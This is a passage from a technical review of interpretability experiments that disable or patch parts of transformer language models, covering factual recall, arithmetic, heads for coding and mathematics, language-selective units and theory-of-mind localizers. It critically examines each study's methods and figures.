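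Blocking attention to one part of the input increases the attention weights on the rest, because the weights still have to add up to one. If the last position gives a weight of 0.5 to the subject of a sentence, 0.3 to the words after it and 0.2 to the first token, blocking the subject changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The last position loses the subject's input and also takes in more from everywhere else, and this increase can cause some of the damage.

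Besides attention knockout, Geva and colleagues used a simpler intervention. They set the output of the MLP blocks or the attention blocks to zero at a single position for ten consecutive layers.

### One fact on its way through GPT-2

The factual recall experiments used two models that are now old, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, *Beats Music* is the subject, *is owned by* expresses the relation, and *Apple* is the attribute that the model has to supply.

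The last token of the subject is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name. Geva and colleagues applied the model's final read-out to the vector at this position in each layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included *Marvel*, *Avenger*, *Tony* and *Stark* at layer 40 of GPT-2. The share of the 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words, rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

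Zeroing early MLP blocks at that position lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues conclude that the early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject before the model has established which one is needed to complete the prompt. With "Beats Music", for example, the MLP block of layer 20 added a vector that favours *Apple*, *iPod* and *cloud*.

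The information then has to reach the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The experimenters blocked attention from this position in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and slid the window through the network. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% at the depth where it had the largest effect. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect later, in the middle to upper layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

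When the subject's information reaches the last position, the attention blocks there often output the answer. Geva and colleagues read out these blocks' output and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. For the MLP blocks, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for GPT-2's attention blocks to 30.2%.

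In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the layer where attention extracted it, so the heads were not just copying a word that already stood out. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the experimenters found a head whose weights link the subject directly to the answer. One such head, in layer 37, links *iPod* to *Apple*. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45, at 50–94% of the model's depth.

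A further experiment linked the stages by giving the attention blocks an early, unenriched version of the subject's vector, which made them extract the answer up to 50% less often. Using early versions of the other words' vectors reduced extraction less.

### How far the recall stages hold up

Each window covers almost a fifth of the network, so the experiment shows the order of the stages better than their exact depth. Narrower windows would locate the stages more precisely, but they can miss an effect. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the answer's probability hardly changed, perhaps because several layers pass on the same information.

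Some of the measured loss also had little to do with the facts, because models of this kind attend strongly to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and blocking it does damage in itself. When the first token was left unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation had lowered the probability by about 20% throughout layers 5 to 20, and this drop shrank to less than 5%. The two peaks remained in both models, so the correction does not change the order of the stages.

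The 88% figure needs care too, because it measures related words in the subject's vector, not correct answers. A vector could lose most of these words and still contain the one fact needed to complete the prompt. The evidence that the answer depends on enrichment comes from the experiment with early vectors, where the loss was smaller.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) complicates the idea that the relation determines what information the last position retrieves. The study uses Pythia-2.8b and mainly measures how much each component adds to the score of each possible answer. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the Colosseum and raise the scores of facts about it, such as *Italy* and *Rome*. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many country names, almost regardless of the subject. *Italy* scores highest because both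 groups of heads raise its score.

Some subject heads promote the same fact regardless of the relation in the prompt. One still promotes *basketball* when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". If the model reaches its answer by adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation, blocking the relation would also hurt the answer, because it would remove the general support for countries. The knockout result therefore shows that the last position needs the relation, but not whether the relation determines which fact is retrieved about the subject or only adds its own contribution to the answer.

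### Recall in later models

Geva and colleagues tested two GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on 17 models and reported four in detail, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers added noise to the subject until recall worsened, then restored the clean output of one block and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. At the last subject token, restoring early MLP blocks helped most in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention blocks helped more, and the effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

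A second test by Choe and colleagues suggested the opposite. They restored the state at a layer but held the attention blocks at their noisy values to keep those blocks from contributing. This made little difference in the Qwen-based models. They concluded that the test had not suppressed attention enough, so they switched to zeroing blocks in five consecutive layers at the last subject token. With this method, early attention again mattered more than the MLP blocks in these models.

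Their explanation may be right, but restoring a block tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while holding it at a noisy value tests whether it is necessary. Early attention in Qwen could be sufficient without being necessary if other blocks supply the same information. The zeroing test doesn't show whether it is necessary for correct answers, because it counts predicted tokens related to the subject instead. The finding also covers only one model family, since the DeepSeek model is itself a Qwen model.

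Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for the layers on which facts depend in order to catch false statements while a model writes. They used TriviaQA questions that the model could answer, and zeroed all the MLP blocks in a window w of seven layers. The score of a window is

Δ(w) = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, window w zeroed)

averaged over the tokens of the answer. It was highest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B (41–59% of depth) and in Qwen2.5-7B (46–68%), though the effect in Qwen was spread more widely. In Mistral-7B the peak was at layers 20 to 26 (66–84%). These layer numbers start from zero, as do those for Llama below.

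Ryu and colleagues got a score of 9.6 when they zeroed MLP blocks and 3.9 when they zeroed attention blocks. If the logarithms are natural, the answer's probability fell by factors of roughly 15,000 and 47, respectively. Zeroing both together gave 8.4, slightly better than zeroing the MLP blocks alone, so the score can't be a simple measure of lost information. Some of the loss from zeroing only the MLP blocks probably arises because the attention blocks then receive vectors unlike any in training, and their outputs make the model's predictions worse.

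Ryu and colleagues left layers 0 to 7 out of the search because they thought these layers handle language in general and would obscure the result. The peak in the middle is therefore consistent with the finding that early MLP blocks enrich the subject. They also didn't compare token positions, so a middle window could matter because it enriches the subject or because it works on the answer at the end.

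Function words such as *the* provide a partial control. Zeroing the chosen window hardly changed their probability, so the model had not simply broken down. But function words are easy to predict from their neighbours, so a generally weakened model would also lose less on them. When the model stated something untrue, its invented words also depended unusually strongly on the same window. The window thus seems to help produce specific content, whether or not it is correct, and finding it doesn't locate a store of true facts.

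A small result in *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) fits the view that attention delivers the fact. The paper examined the last MLP block of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on 20 prompts. Zeroing the 20 neurons that an earlier method had identified as storing each fact raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, while ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. The result applies to a single block in a very small model, and gives little evidence about the early and middle MLP blocks where the other studies place enrichment.

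### Tracing the numbers in a sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the corresponding early account of arithmetic. They patched activations instead of blocking them. The model first answered one question, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?", and the experimenters stored the output of every block. They then ran a question with other numbers and inserted one stored output at a time. If r is the answer to the first question, r′ the answer to the second, and P* the probability after the insertion, the effect of a block is

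IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

Suppose the insertion raises the probability of r from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of r′ from 0.6 to 0.3. The terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

In GPT-J, the effect was large in the first MLP block at the positions of the numbers, as expected, since the numbers were what differed. It was also large at the last position, in attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and MLP blocks around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and the MLP blocks then calculate the answer.

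The experimenters tested which blocks carry the numbers and which produce the result, using pairs of sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Blocks that carry the numbers should still have an effect, because the numbers change, while blocks that produce the result should have almost none. The attention blocks kept their effect, and the late MLP blocks lost most of theirs. The late MLP effect also emerged in a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, when training on sums with three numbers raised its accuracy to about 40%.

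### Calculation at the last token alone

Patching can show that a block carries relevant information, but not how much of the network is needed for arithmetic. To find out, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed as much as possible from Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They used problems such as 42 + 20 − 15, which the model had to answer in one token without writing out any steps. The numbers ran from 0 to 100, and each was a single token.

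Their first intervention prevents the early layers from combining the numbers. At a chosen layer, it replaces the vector at each position with an average over many problems of the same form that have the same token at that position. For the 20 in 42 + 20 − 15, the average covers problems such as 7 + 20 − 3 and 61 + 20 − 48. The new vector can still indicate that the token is 20 and that it is the second of three numbers. It cannot reflect the 42, because the first number varies across the problems in the average. Mamidanna and colleagues call this context-aware mean ablation. If x is the problem, xₜ its token at position t, and m(x, t, L) the vector there after L layers, the replacement is

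x̃ₜ = average of m(x′, t, L) over problems x′ with x′ₜ = xₜ

The second intervention works like attention knockout and covers the rest of the network. Each position before the last can attend only to itself and to a marker that opens the text. The last position can attend to all the others, but only in a few layers, after which it is limited to itself and the marker. The intervention never blocks attention to the marker because doing so severely degraded performance, much as blocking the first token had in GPT-2.

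On problems of the form A + B + C, the model still worked when the averaging extended through layer 14 but failed when it extended through layer 15. After layer 14, the last position needed to attend to the numbers only in layers 15 and 16. The remaining computation happened at that position alone, in layers 17 to 31.

Mamidanna and colleagues report the result as faithfulness, the share of problems solved by the intact model that the stripped model also solves. For A + B + C it was 99.5%. The intact model solved 99.4% of all such problems, so the stripped model must have solved at least 98.9%. The same two layers also served for other problems, but not for all:

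| Prompt for Llama-3-8B | Accuracy of the intact model | Faithfulness of the stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about adding cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

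The low figure for A − B + C may reflect the intact model's lower accuracy on these problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 97.7% of them, and the same restrictions preserved 96.7% of its correct answers. The failures in the last two rows are more serious, because the intact model adds two numbers almost perfectly in a story or a program and the stripped model cannot. Those prompts need some exchange of information between tokens that plain sums don't, so the two layers don't form a general mechanism that the model uses for every sum.

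The experimenters also tested the intact model by blocking attention from the last position to the other tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking it at layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every kind of problem, and blocking it at layer 16 did so on all but two. Blocking it at layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B − C and A − B + C, even though the stripped model could solve A − B − C without moving information from other tokens to the last position at that layer. A connection that the intact model needs can therefore be unnecessary in a network with different restrictions.

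Very few heads carried the numbers. The experimenters removed the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 from the stripped model one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal did the least harm. With 59 removed, accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5%. Removing three more lowered it to 8.5%. Of the last five heads, one attended mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third.

This shows that Llama does not need to add A and B at the position of B and pass the sum along to solve such problems. It can still work in steps at the last position, as the J-lens readings of *nine* and then *seven* suggest Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The intact Llama may also calculate partial sums at earlier positions without depending on them.

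This map depended on the choice of replacement value. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping the early layers from combining the numbers: inserting each token's original vector, averaging over random tokens, letting each token attend only to itself and the marker, and running each token through the early layers alone. Faithfulness was zero every time. An experimenter who had tried only these would have wrongly concluded that the numbers must interact in the early layers. The model relies on those layers for information about the kind of problem, which the context-aware average preserves.

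The results were less clean in older models. GPT-J needed eight layers of transfer, from layer 9 to layer 16, and kept 64.7% of its correct additions. These layers overlap with those where Stolfo and colleagues saw attention carry the numbers in the same model. Pythia-6.9B needed seven layers and kept 62.0%. Mamidanna and colleagues could not test Qwen or Gemma because those models split numbers into separate digits, and the method requires one token per number.

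Their result also supports the suggestion that Llama's layer 15, one of the two layers that written mathematics depended on most, carries the numbers to the last position.

### Where recall and arithmetic part

| Stage | Recall, according to Geva and colleagues | Arithmetic, according to Stolfo and colleagues and Mamidanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | Early MLP blocks add facts at the subject's last token | Each number can stay unaffected by the others |
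| Transfer to the last position | Relation first, then subject, in middle to upper layers | Numbers, in layers 11–18 of GPT-J or 15–16 of Llama-3-8B |
| After the transfer | Attention has often delivered the answer already | MLP blocks produce the result, around layer 20 in GPT-J |

In both tasks, information stays at the positions of the words it came from for much of the network, and attention then moves it to the last position. The processing before that move may differ less between the tasks than the table suggests. Context-aware mean ablation removes only the information a position has received from other tokens, so it preserves anything the early MLP blocks add to the vector for 20 based on that token alone. These blocks may therefore enrich a number much as they enrich a name, and the experiment would not detect it.

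Recall and arithmetic differ more clearly after the transfer. GPT-J was studied on both tasks. In recall, its attention output at the last position already ranked the right fact first for 76.7% of prompts. In arithmetic, attention blocks moved the numbers to the last position, and later MLP blocks produced the result. In Llama-3-8B, the correct number began to appear reliably among the top three candidates only around layer 24, about eight layers after the transfer ended. This difference makes sense because a model can store a fact such as the owner of Beats Music in its weights, but not the result of every sum.

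If recall and arithmetic use different pathways, it should be possible to harm either one and spare the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a double dissociation of this sort in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, although their reasoning tasks involve no arithmetic. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles in which the model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They compared the activity of layers, heads and MLP neurons on the two sets, labelled the components that differed reliably, and then zeroed or replaced them.

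| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for recall | −15% | −2% |
| Labelled for reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

The pattern matches a double dissociation, but there is very little evidence for it. With 30 questions on each side, a loss of 15% amounts to four or five answers at most. Some reasoning questions also contain their own answer. In one, the prompt includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the model must name the continent Paris is in.

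The conclusion about depth is even weaker. Fartale and colleagues assign recall to early and middle layers and reasoning to deeper ones, yet the layers they found to be consistently specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall included 17, 19 and 25. There were 15 recall layers, more than half the network. Zeroing all of them would presumably have made the model unusable, so the ablation must have covered a smaller set. They also claim in the abstract that the same pattern holds for Llama and Mistral models, but they describe experiments only on Qwen and list Llama and Mistral as future work in the conclusion.

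The evidence on recall and arithmetic themselves is indirect. Stolfo and colleagues compared sums with factual questions and reported that the pattern they had found was specific to arithmetic, but they inserted activations and did not test whether removing a component harms only one of the tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two abilities seem to depend on some of the same layers. The window of MLP blocks that mattered most for trivia answers, layers 12 to 18, contains the two layers that written mathematics depended on most, 15 and 18. But removing either layer alone lowered trivia scores far less than mathematics scores. Recall may be spread over neighbouring MLP blocks that can replace one another, while arithmetic may rely on one or two specific blocks. Testing this would require running sums and factual questions with one-token answers through the same ablations, for instance blocking attention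 at layers 15 and 16 and then zeroing the MLP blocks one by one, which none of these studies did.

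## Disabling components selected for coding, language or social reasoning

In the experiments described so far, researchers disable a chosen layer or block and then measure which abilities suffer. They can also start with an ability, search the whole model for the components it depends on, and disable all of them together. If that ability collapses and the others survive, the components are selective for it, and their layers suggest how deep in the model this kind of processing happens. Any weakness in the search also weakens the resulting map, and researchers who test too few other abilities can mistake general damage for a selective effect.

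### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. To find the five that matter most for a task, an experimenter could disable each head in turn, leave the most important one off, and repeat until five are off. This takes about 5,120 tests of the model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a method that takes only 100 or 200 tests, plus trial runs to choose how many heads to disable at once. In each test, the researchers zero the outputs of a random group of heads and score the model on a sample of the task's questions. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they ran 100 tests with about 20 heads off in each, and balanced the groups so that every head was off about twice.

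The researchers then have to work out which heads caused the low scores. Let y be the list of scores, Φ a table of zeros and ones that records which heads were off in which test, and x the unknown effect of each head. If the effects roughly add up, then y ≈ β₀ + Φx, where β₀ is the score with every head on. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 scores, many different solutions fit. The researchers use the lasso, a form of regression that picks the x with the smallest value of

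(1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where M is the number of tests and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the effects. The first term grows when the solution fits the scores badly. The second, weighted by λ, grows with every effect that is not zero, so the lasso explains the scores with few heads. Suppose the model scores about 78% in 98 of the tests and about 50% in the other two. If only one head was off in both of those tests and on in all the rest, the lasso gives it an effect of nearly −28 and leaves the others close to zero.

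The shortcut is somewhat less accurate than the full search. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the five heads from the full search lowered the GSM8K score by 55.4 points, while disabling the five from 100 group tests lowered it by 48.4. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, the losses were 20.0 and 16.0 points. Assuming that effects add up is therefore good enough to find heads that matter, though not always the same ones as the full search. On average, 100 group tests found a third of the five heads whose individual removal lowered the GSM8K score most.

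### Heads for code and heads for nearly everything

The researchers looked for heads responsible for mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six instruction-tuned models. They then tested the models with the selected heads disabled on four general benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The table shows the average drop in percentage points when they zeroed the five heads selected for each ability. The last column gives the largest average drop on the general benchmarks for any of the four sets of heads.

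| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming | General tests, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 1.8 |

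The two model families differ more on coding in relative terms than in percentage points. Each Llama model lost about a fifth of its intact score on MBPP, while the Qwen models lost more than nine tenths. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 36.0% to zero. But the intact 14B model had scored well below the intact 3B model (53.6%), so it probably loses points for how it formats its programs. Disabling heads that control formatting could then bring the score to zero even if those heads are not needed for programming itself.

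In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the selected coding heads lowered the MBPP score by 11.7 points, compared with about 1 point for five random heads. Zeroing the selected heads also lowered the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, which the researchers had not used to find the heads.

The search sometimes also returned heads that harmed many tasks when disabled. The researchers call these universal heads and removed them from the lists of heads for single abilities. One is L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B (head 29 of layer 1, counting both from zero).

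| Test | Intact model | Five coding heads removed | L1H29 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% | Not reported | 1.2% |
| MBPP | 58.4% | 46.7% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 68.3% | 51.6% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 78.6% | 30.0% |
| BoolQ | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2% | 54.1% | 22.8% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 67.3% | 23.2% |
| Rhyming | 65.5% | Not reported | 66.3% |

Removing this single head, L1H29, lowered the GSM8K score by 77 points and brought several multiple-choice scores down to about the level of guessing. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. It scored zero on MBPP, where it wrote the same function, a check for prime numbers, for every problem. It could evidently still produce code, so the zero doesn't show that L1H29 contains programming skill. The model still rhymed and swore when tested, perhaps because neither test requires a long, coherent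 answer. The swearing test counts swear words in the replies to 12 prompts.

L1H29 is in the second layer, close to the cornerstone blocks whose removal reduced Llama 3 8B to guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not class the second layer's attention block as a cornerstone, even though removing it disables all 32 of the layer's heads, including L1H29. The two versions of Llama may differ, or removing L1H29 alone may do more damage than removing the whole block if the other heads' outputs are useful only when combined with its output.

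The coding heads look far more selective than L1H29, but the general tests are a weak check of this. MBPP requires the model to write a program, while all four general tests let it choose an answer by likelihood, which it can still do after damage that leaves it unable to write a correct answer. The evidence is better for the mathematics heads, because removing them also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a set of short sums that the paper groups with its likelihood-scored tests. There is no such check for coding, and the detailed results don't include the effect of removing the coding heads on GSM8K, which also requires written answers. The experiment therefore separates coding from answering multiple-choice questions, but not from writing long, exact answers in general.

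Ablation can make a component that handles a test's format look like one that supports an ability. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller models, removing the head L0H14 lowered MMLU by 36.7 points, to about 24%, and also lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. An experimenter with only these two tests might have called it a knowledge head. But removing it did not lower scores on ARC-Challenge, which also tests knowledge, and the researchers conclude that such heads may handle a question format.

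### Where the coding heads lie

The paper lists the selected heads, so their depths are easy to work out. The table gives the five heads for each ability in order of depth.

| Model | Coding heads | Mathematics heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6%, 50%, 78%, 100%, 100% | 41%, 44%, 50%, 53%, 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4%, 7%, 14%, 18%, 64% | 32%, 46%, 54%, 61%, 68% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19%, 25%, 56%, 56%, 69% | 38%, 38%, 44%, 56%, 100% |
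| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4%, 32%, 43%, 64%, 71% | 4%, 4%, 4%, 7%, 75% |

Independent evidence supports the cluster of mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of these heads, L15H13 and L16H21, account for 35 points of the loss on GSM8K. According to the paper, Nikankin and colleagues had already found in 2024 that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number of a sum and L15H13 to the second. Mamidanna and colleagues found that numbers move to the last position in the same two layers, 15 and 16, of Llama-3-8B.

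The coding heads, by contrast, are spread from the start of the network to the end, and no depth is common to all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, four search methods agreed on only one coding head, L24H31, at 78% of depth. No single coding head mattered much. Removing only the top-ranked one accounted for 1.4 of the 16.0 points lost in that run, while removing only the top mathematics head accounted for 28.1 of 48.4.

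The lists also place one of Qwen-2.5-3B's coding heads in layer 33, though the paper reports that the model has 32 layers. The coding heads listed for Llama-3.2-3B include L0H16, whose removal alone lowers MMLU by 35.9 points. Removing the coding heads lowered MMLU by only about one point, so the listed set presumably differs from those used for the averages. This evidence doesn't establish a location for coding in any of these models. The whole-layer experiments don't establish one for Qwen 2.5-7B either, because removing layer 23 harmed both bracket matching and arithmetic, and none of the coding heads are in that layer.

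### Units that respond to sentences

To find the components involved in fluency and grammar, researchers have borrowed the functional localizer from neuroscience, where it finds brain regions that respond more strongly to one kind of material than to a closely matched control. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied one to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They recorded the activation of every unit, meaning every number in the vector that leaves each layer, for 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units.

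They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic:

t = (a − b) / √(s²/240 + u²/240)

Here a and b are the unit's average activations on sentences and on non-words, and s² and u² are the corresponding variances. A small but consistent difference can rank above a large but variable one. If a unit averages 0.5 on sentences and 0.2 on non-words, with a variance of 0.04 on both, its t is 16.4. A unit with averages of 5 and 2 and variances of 100 has a t of only 3.3. The t value doesn't show whether later layers use the unit, so ablation is needed to test that.

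AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the top-ranked units in ten models by setting them to zero. These units are entries in the residual stream, so zeroing them amounts to projection ablation along single coordinates rather than disabling a component. With the top 1% of units zeroed, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it continued correctly with "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were zeroed.

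Removing as little as 0.125% of the units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, noticeably lowered scores on two grammar tests and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average effect was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing random units. Within GLUE, scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether it is positive or negative than on two tasks about what follows from a text.

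The consistency across ten models makes this strong evidence that the units are necessary for language, but it doesn't show that they serve only language. They responded less to equations and C++ code than to sentences, but their activity doesn't show what the model needs them for. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand a question put in words, so it fails every verbal task. Human patients, by contrast, can lose much of their language and still calculate or reason about other people. The random control also matches only the number of units ablated, not the size of the values removed.

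*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that removing the units selected for a single grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on grammaticality judgements by 7.61% on average across seven models, compared with 1.68% for random units. This gap is larger than the test with averaged activations suggested. But phenomena that engaged the same units more consistently from one set of sentences to another did not show larger losses, so how reliably a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

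AlKhamissi and colleagues charted how the language units are distributed across layers, but they disabled units throughout the network at once. Their experiment therefore shows that the units matter as a set, but not which layers account for the damage.

### False beliefs and a localizer that failed its controls

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. In one story, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes for a run. While he is out, his wife Linda moves them to the key cabinet. A model asked where James will look for the keys should answer "the drawer". In a true-belief version, James watches Linda move the keys, so the right answer is the cabinet.

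To find theory-of-mind units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activations on ten false-belief stories and ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Both kinds describe a false representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories are about a person who holds it. The researchers removed the top 1% of units from ten instruction-tuned models and tested the models on ToMi, a set of short stories about moved objects. Removing the selected units hurt performance more than removing random units in four models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, but not in the other six.

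Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method with stricter controls in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their three social tests were ToMi, a set of more complex stories, and a set of conversations among several characters. They compared the effect of removing the most active units with that of removing the least active units or 15 random selections. Removing the most active units did not harm performance significantly more than the controls on any of the three tests.

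They also selected units for mathematics by contrasting hard and easy sums. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the most active ones. On all three social tests, removing the units selected for mathematics caused a larger loss than removing those selected for theory of mind, whereas a double dissociation would require the theory of mind units to cause the larger loss on these tests.

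Jamaa and colleagues scored the model's written answers, while AlKhamissi and colleagues used likelihood, which could explain part of the difference in results. Both studies chose the theory-of-mind units from only 20 stories, which may be too few. Even so, the failure on the least active units undermines the method's assumption that a task depends on the units most active during it.

### One weight in a hundred thousand

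In a more widely publicised study, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's individual weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, significantly impairs theory of mind. Stevens Institute of Technology announced the study's publication in *npj Artificial Intelligence* on 28 August 2025, under the title *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*.

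Wu and colleagues gave each weight a sensitivity score, the average of its squared gradient over a set of theory-of-mind questions. The gradient measures how fast the model's error changes when the weight changes, so the answers depend more on weights with high scores. They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, dropped any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, and replaced the remaining selected weights with the average of the other weights in the matrix. They repeated this for 25 proportions of weights and reported results for the proportion that lowered theory-of-mind performance most. Choosing the worst result exaggerates the damage somewhat, but replacing random weights in the same proportions had almost no effect.

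The average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. These averages combine two false-belief scenarios with six true-belief ones, in which nobody is mistaken. Averaging the two groups separately gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | False-belief scenarios | True-belief scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% → 26.0% | 63.3% → 56.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8% → 80.0% | 55.2% → 42.3% |
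| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 53.0% | 61.7% → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% → 18.8% | 72.9% → 51.7% |

Disabling the weights lowered Llama-3-8B's scores mainly on stories in which a character holds a false belief, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mainly on stories in which the character's belief is correct. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B improved slightly on false-belief stories. If the weights were specifically for representing mistaken beliefs, false-belief scores should have fallen most in every model.

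The damage also went beyond social questions. The altered models were worse at repeating text word for word, particularly long text, and most lost accuracy on MMLU. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose in most models, usually slightly. Accuracy fell more on MMLU's questions about moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on those about general facts or school mathematics, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of a link with theory of mind. But the questions on moral scenarios and fallacies also tend to require close reading of a described situation, so the pattern fits a general reading problem equally well.

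Their explanation of the mechanism is also general. Most of the models encode word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of the vectors compared in attention by an angle that depends on the token's position. The altered weights disturb this encoding and weaken attention to the first token, which many heads use as a default target. In one layer, more than 30% of these default targets shifted. In other experiments, blocking attention to the first token also harmed recall and arithmetic. Jamba, which does not use rotary embedding, did not get worse, but much of its architecture also differs from that of the other models, so this single comparison cannot isolate the cause.

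Together, these results show that the model loses information about what appeared in the text and where. Following the keys in a story requires that information, but so does copying a paragraph.

### A broader set of social and non-social tests

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used the localizer again with far more material: 1,400 items written by GPT-5 and modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies, covering false beliefs, moral intentions, communication and economic games. They used these items to select up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models, then zeroed those units. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activity differed least between social and non-social items.

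They tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of questions about theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Removing the selected units lowered performance on both. For theory of mind, the estimated drop was 0.25 compared with the intact model, but only 0.06 compared with removing the control units. If these figures are in log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, a model with 60% accuracy would lose about 6 points when the selected units are removed and between 4 and 5 when the control units are removed. The difference is statistically credible across the 20 models, but most of the loss is unrelated to the units' response to social stories.

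The checks on other abilities were broader than in the earlier studies, and they weakened the claim of selectivity. Performance on two tests of general language did not credibly fall, but the effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than the effect on those tests, so the lack of a clear language deficit may only reflect uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking, which requires the model to follow the changing states of objects and involves no beliefs. The ablation impaired it about as much as theory of mind, while analogical reasoning declined less consistently. The units may therefore help the model track where things are, which it must do before it can work out what James believes in a false-belief story.

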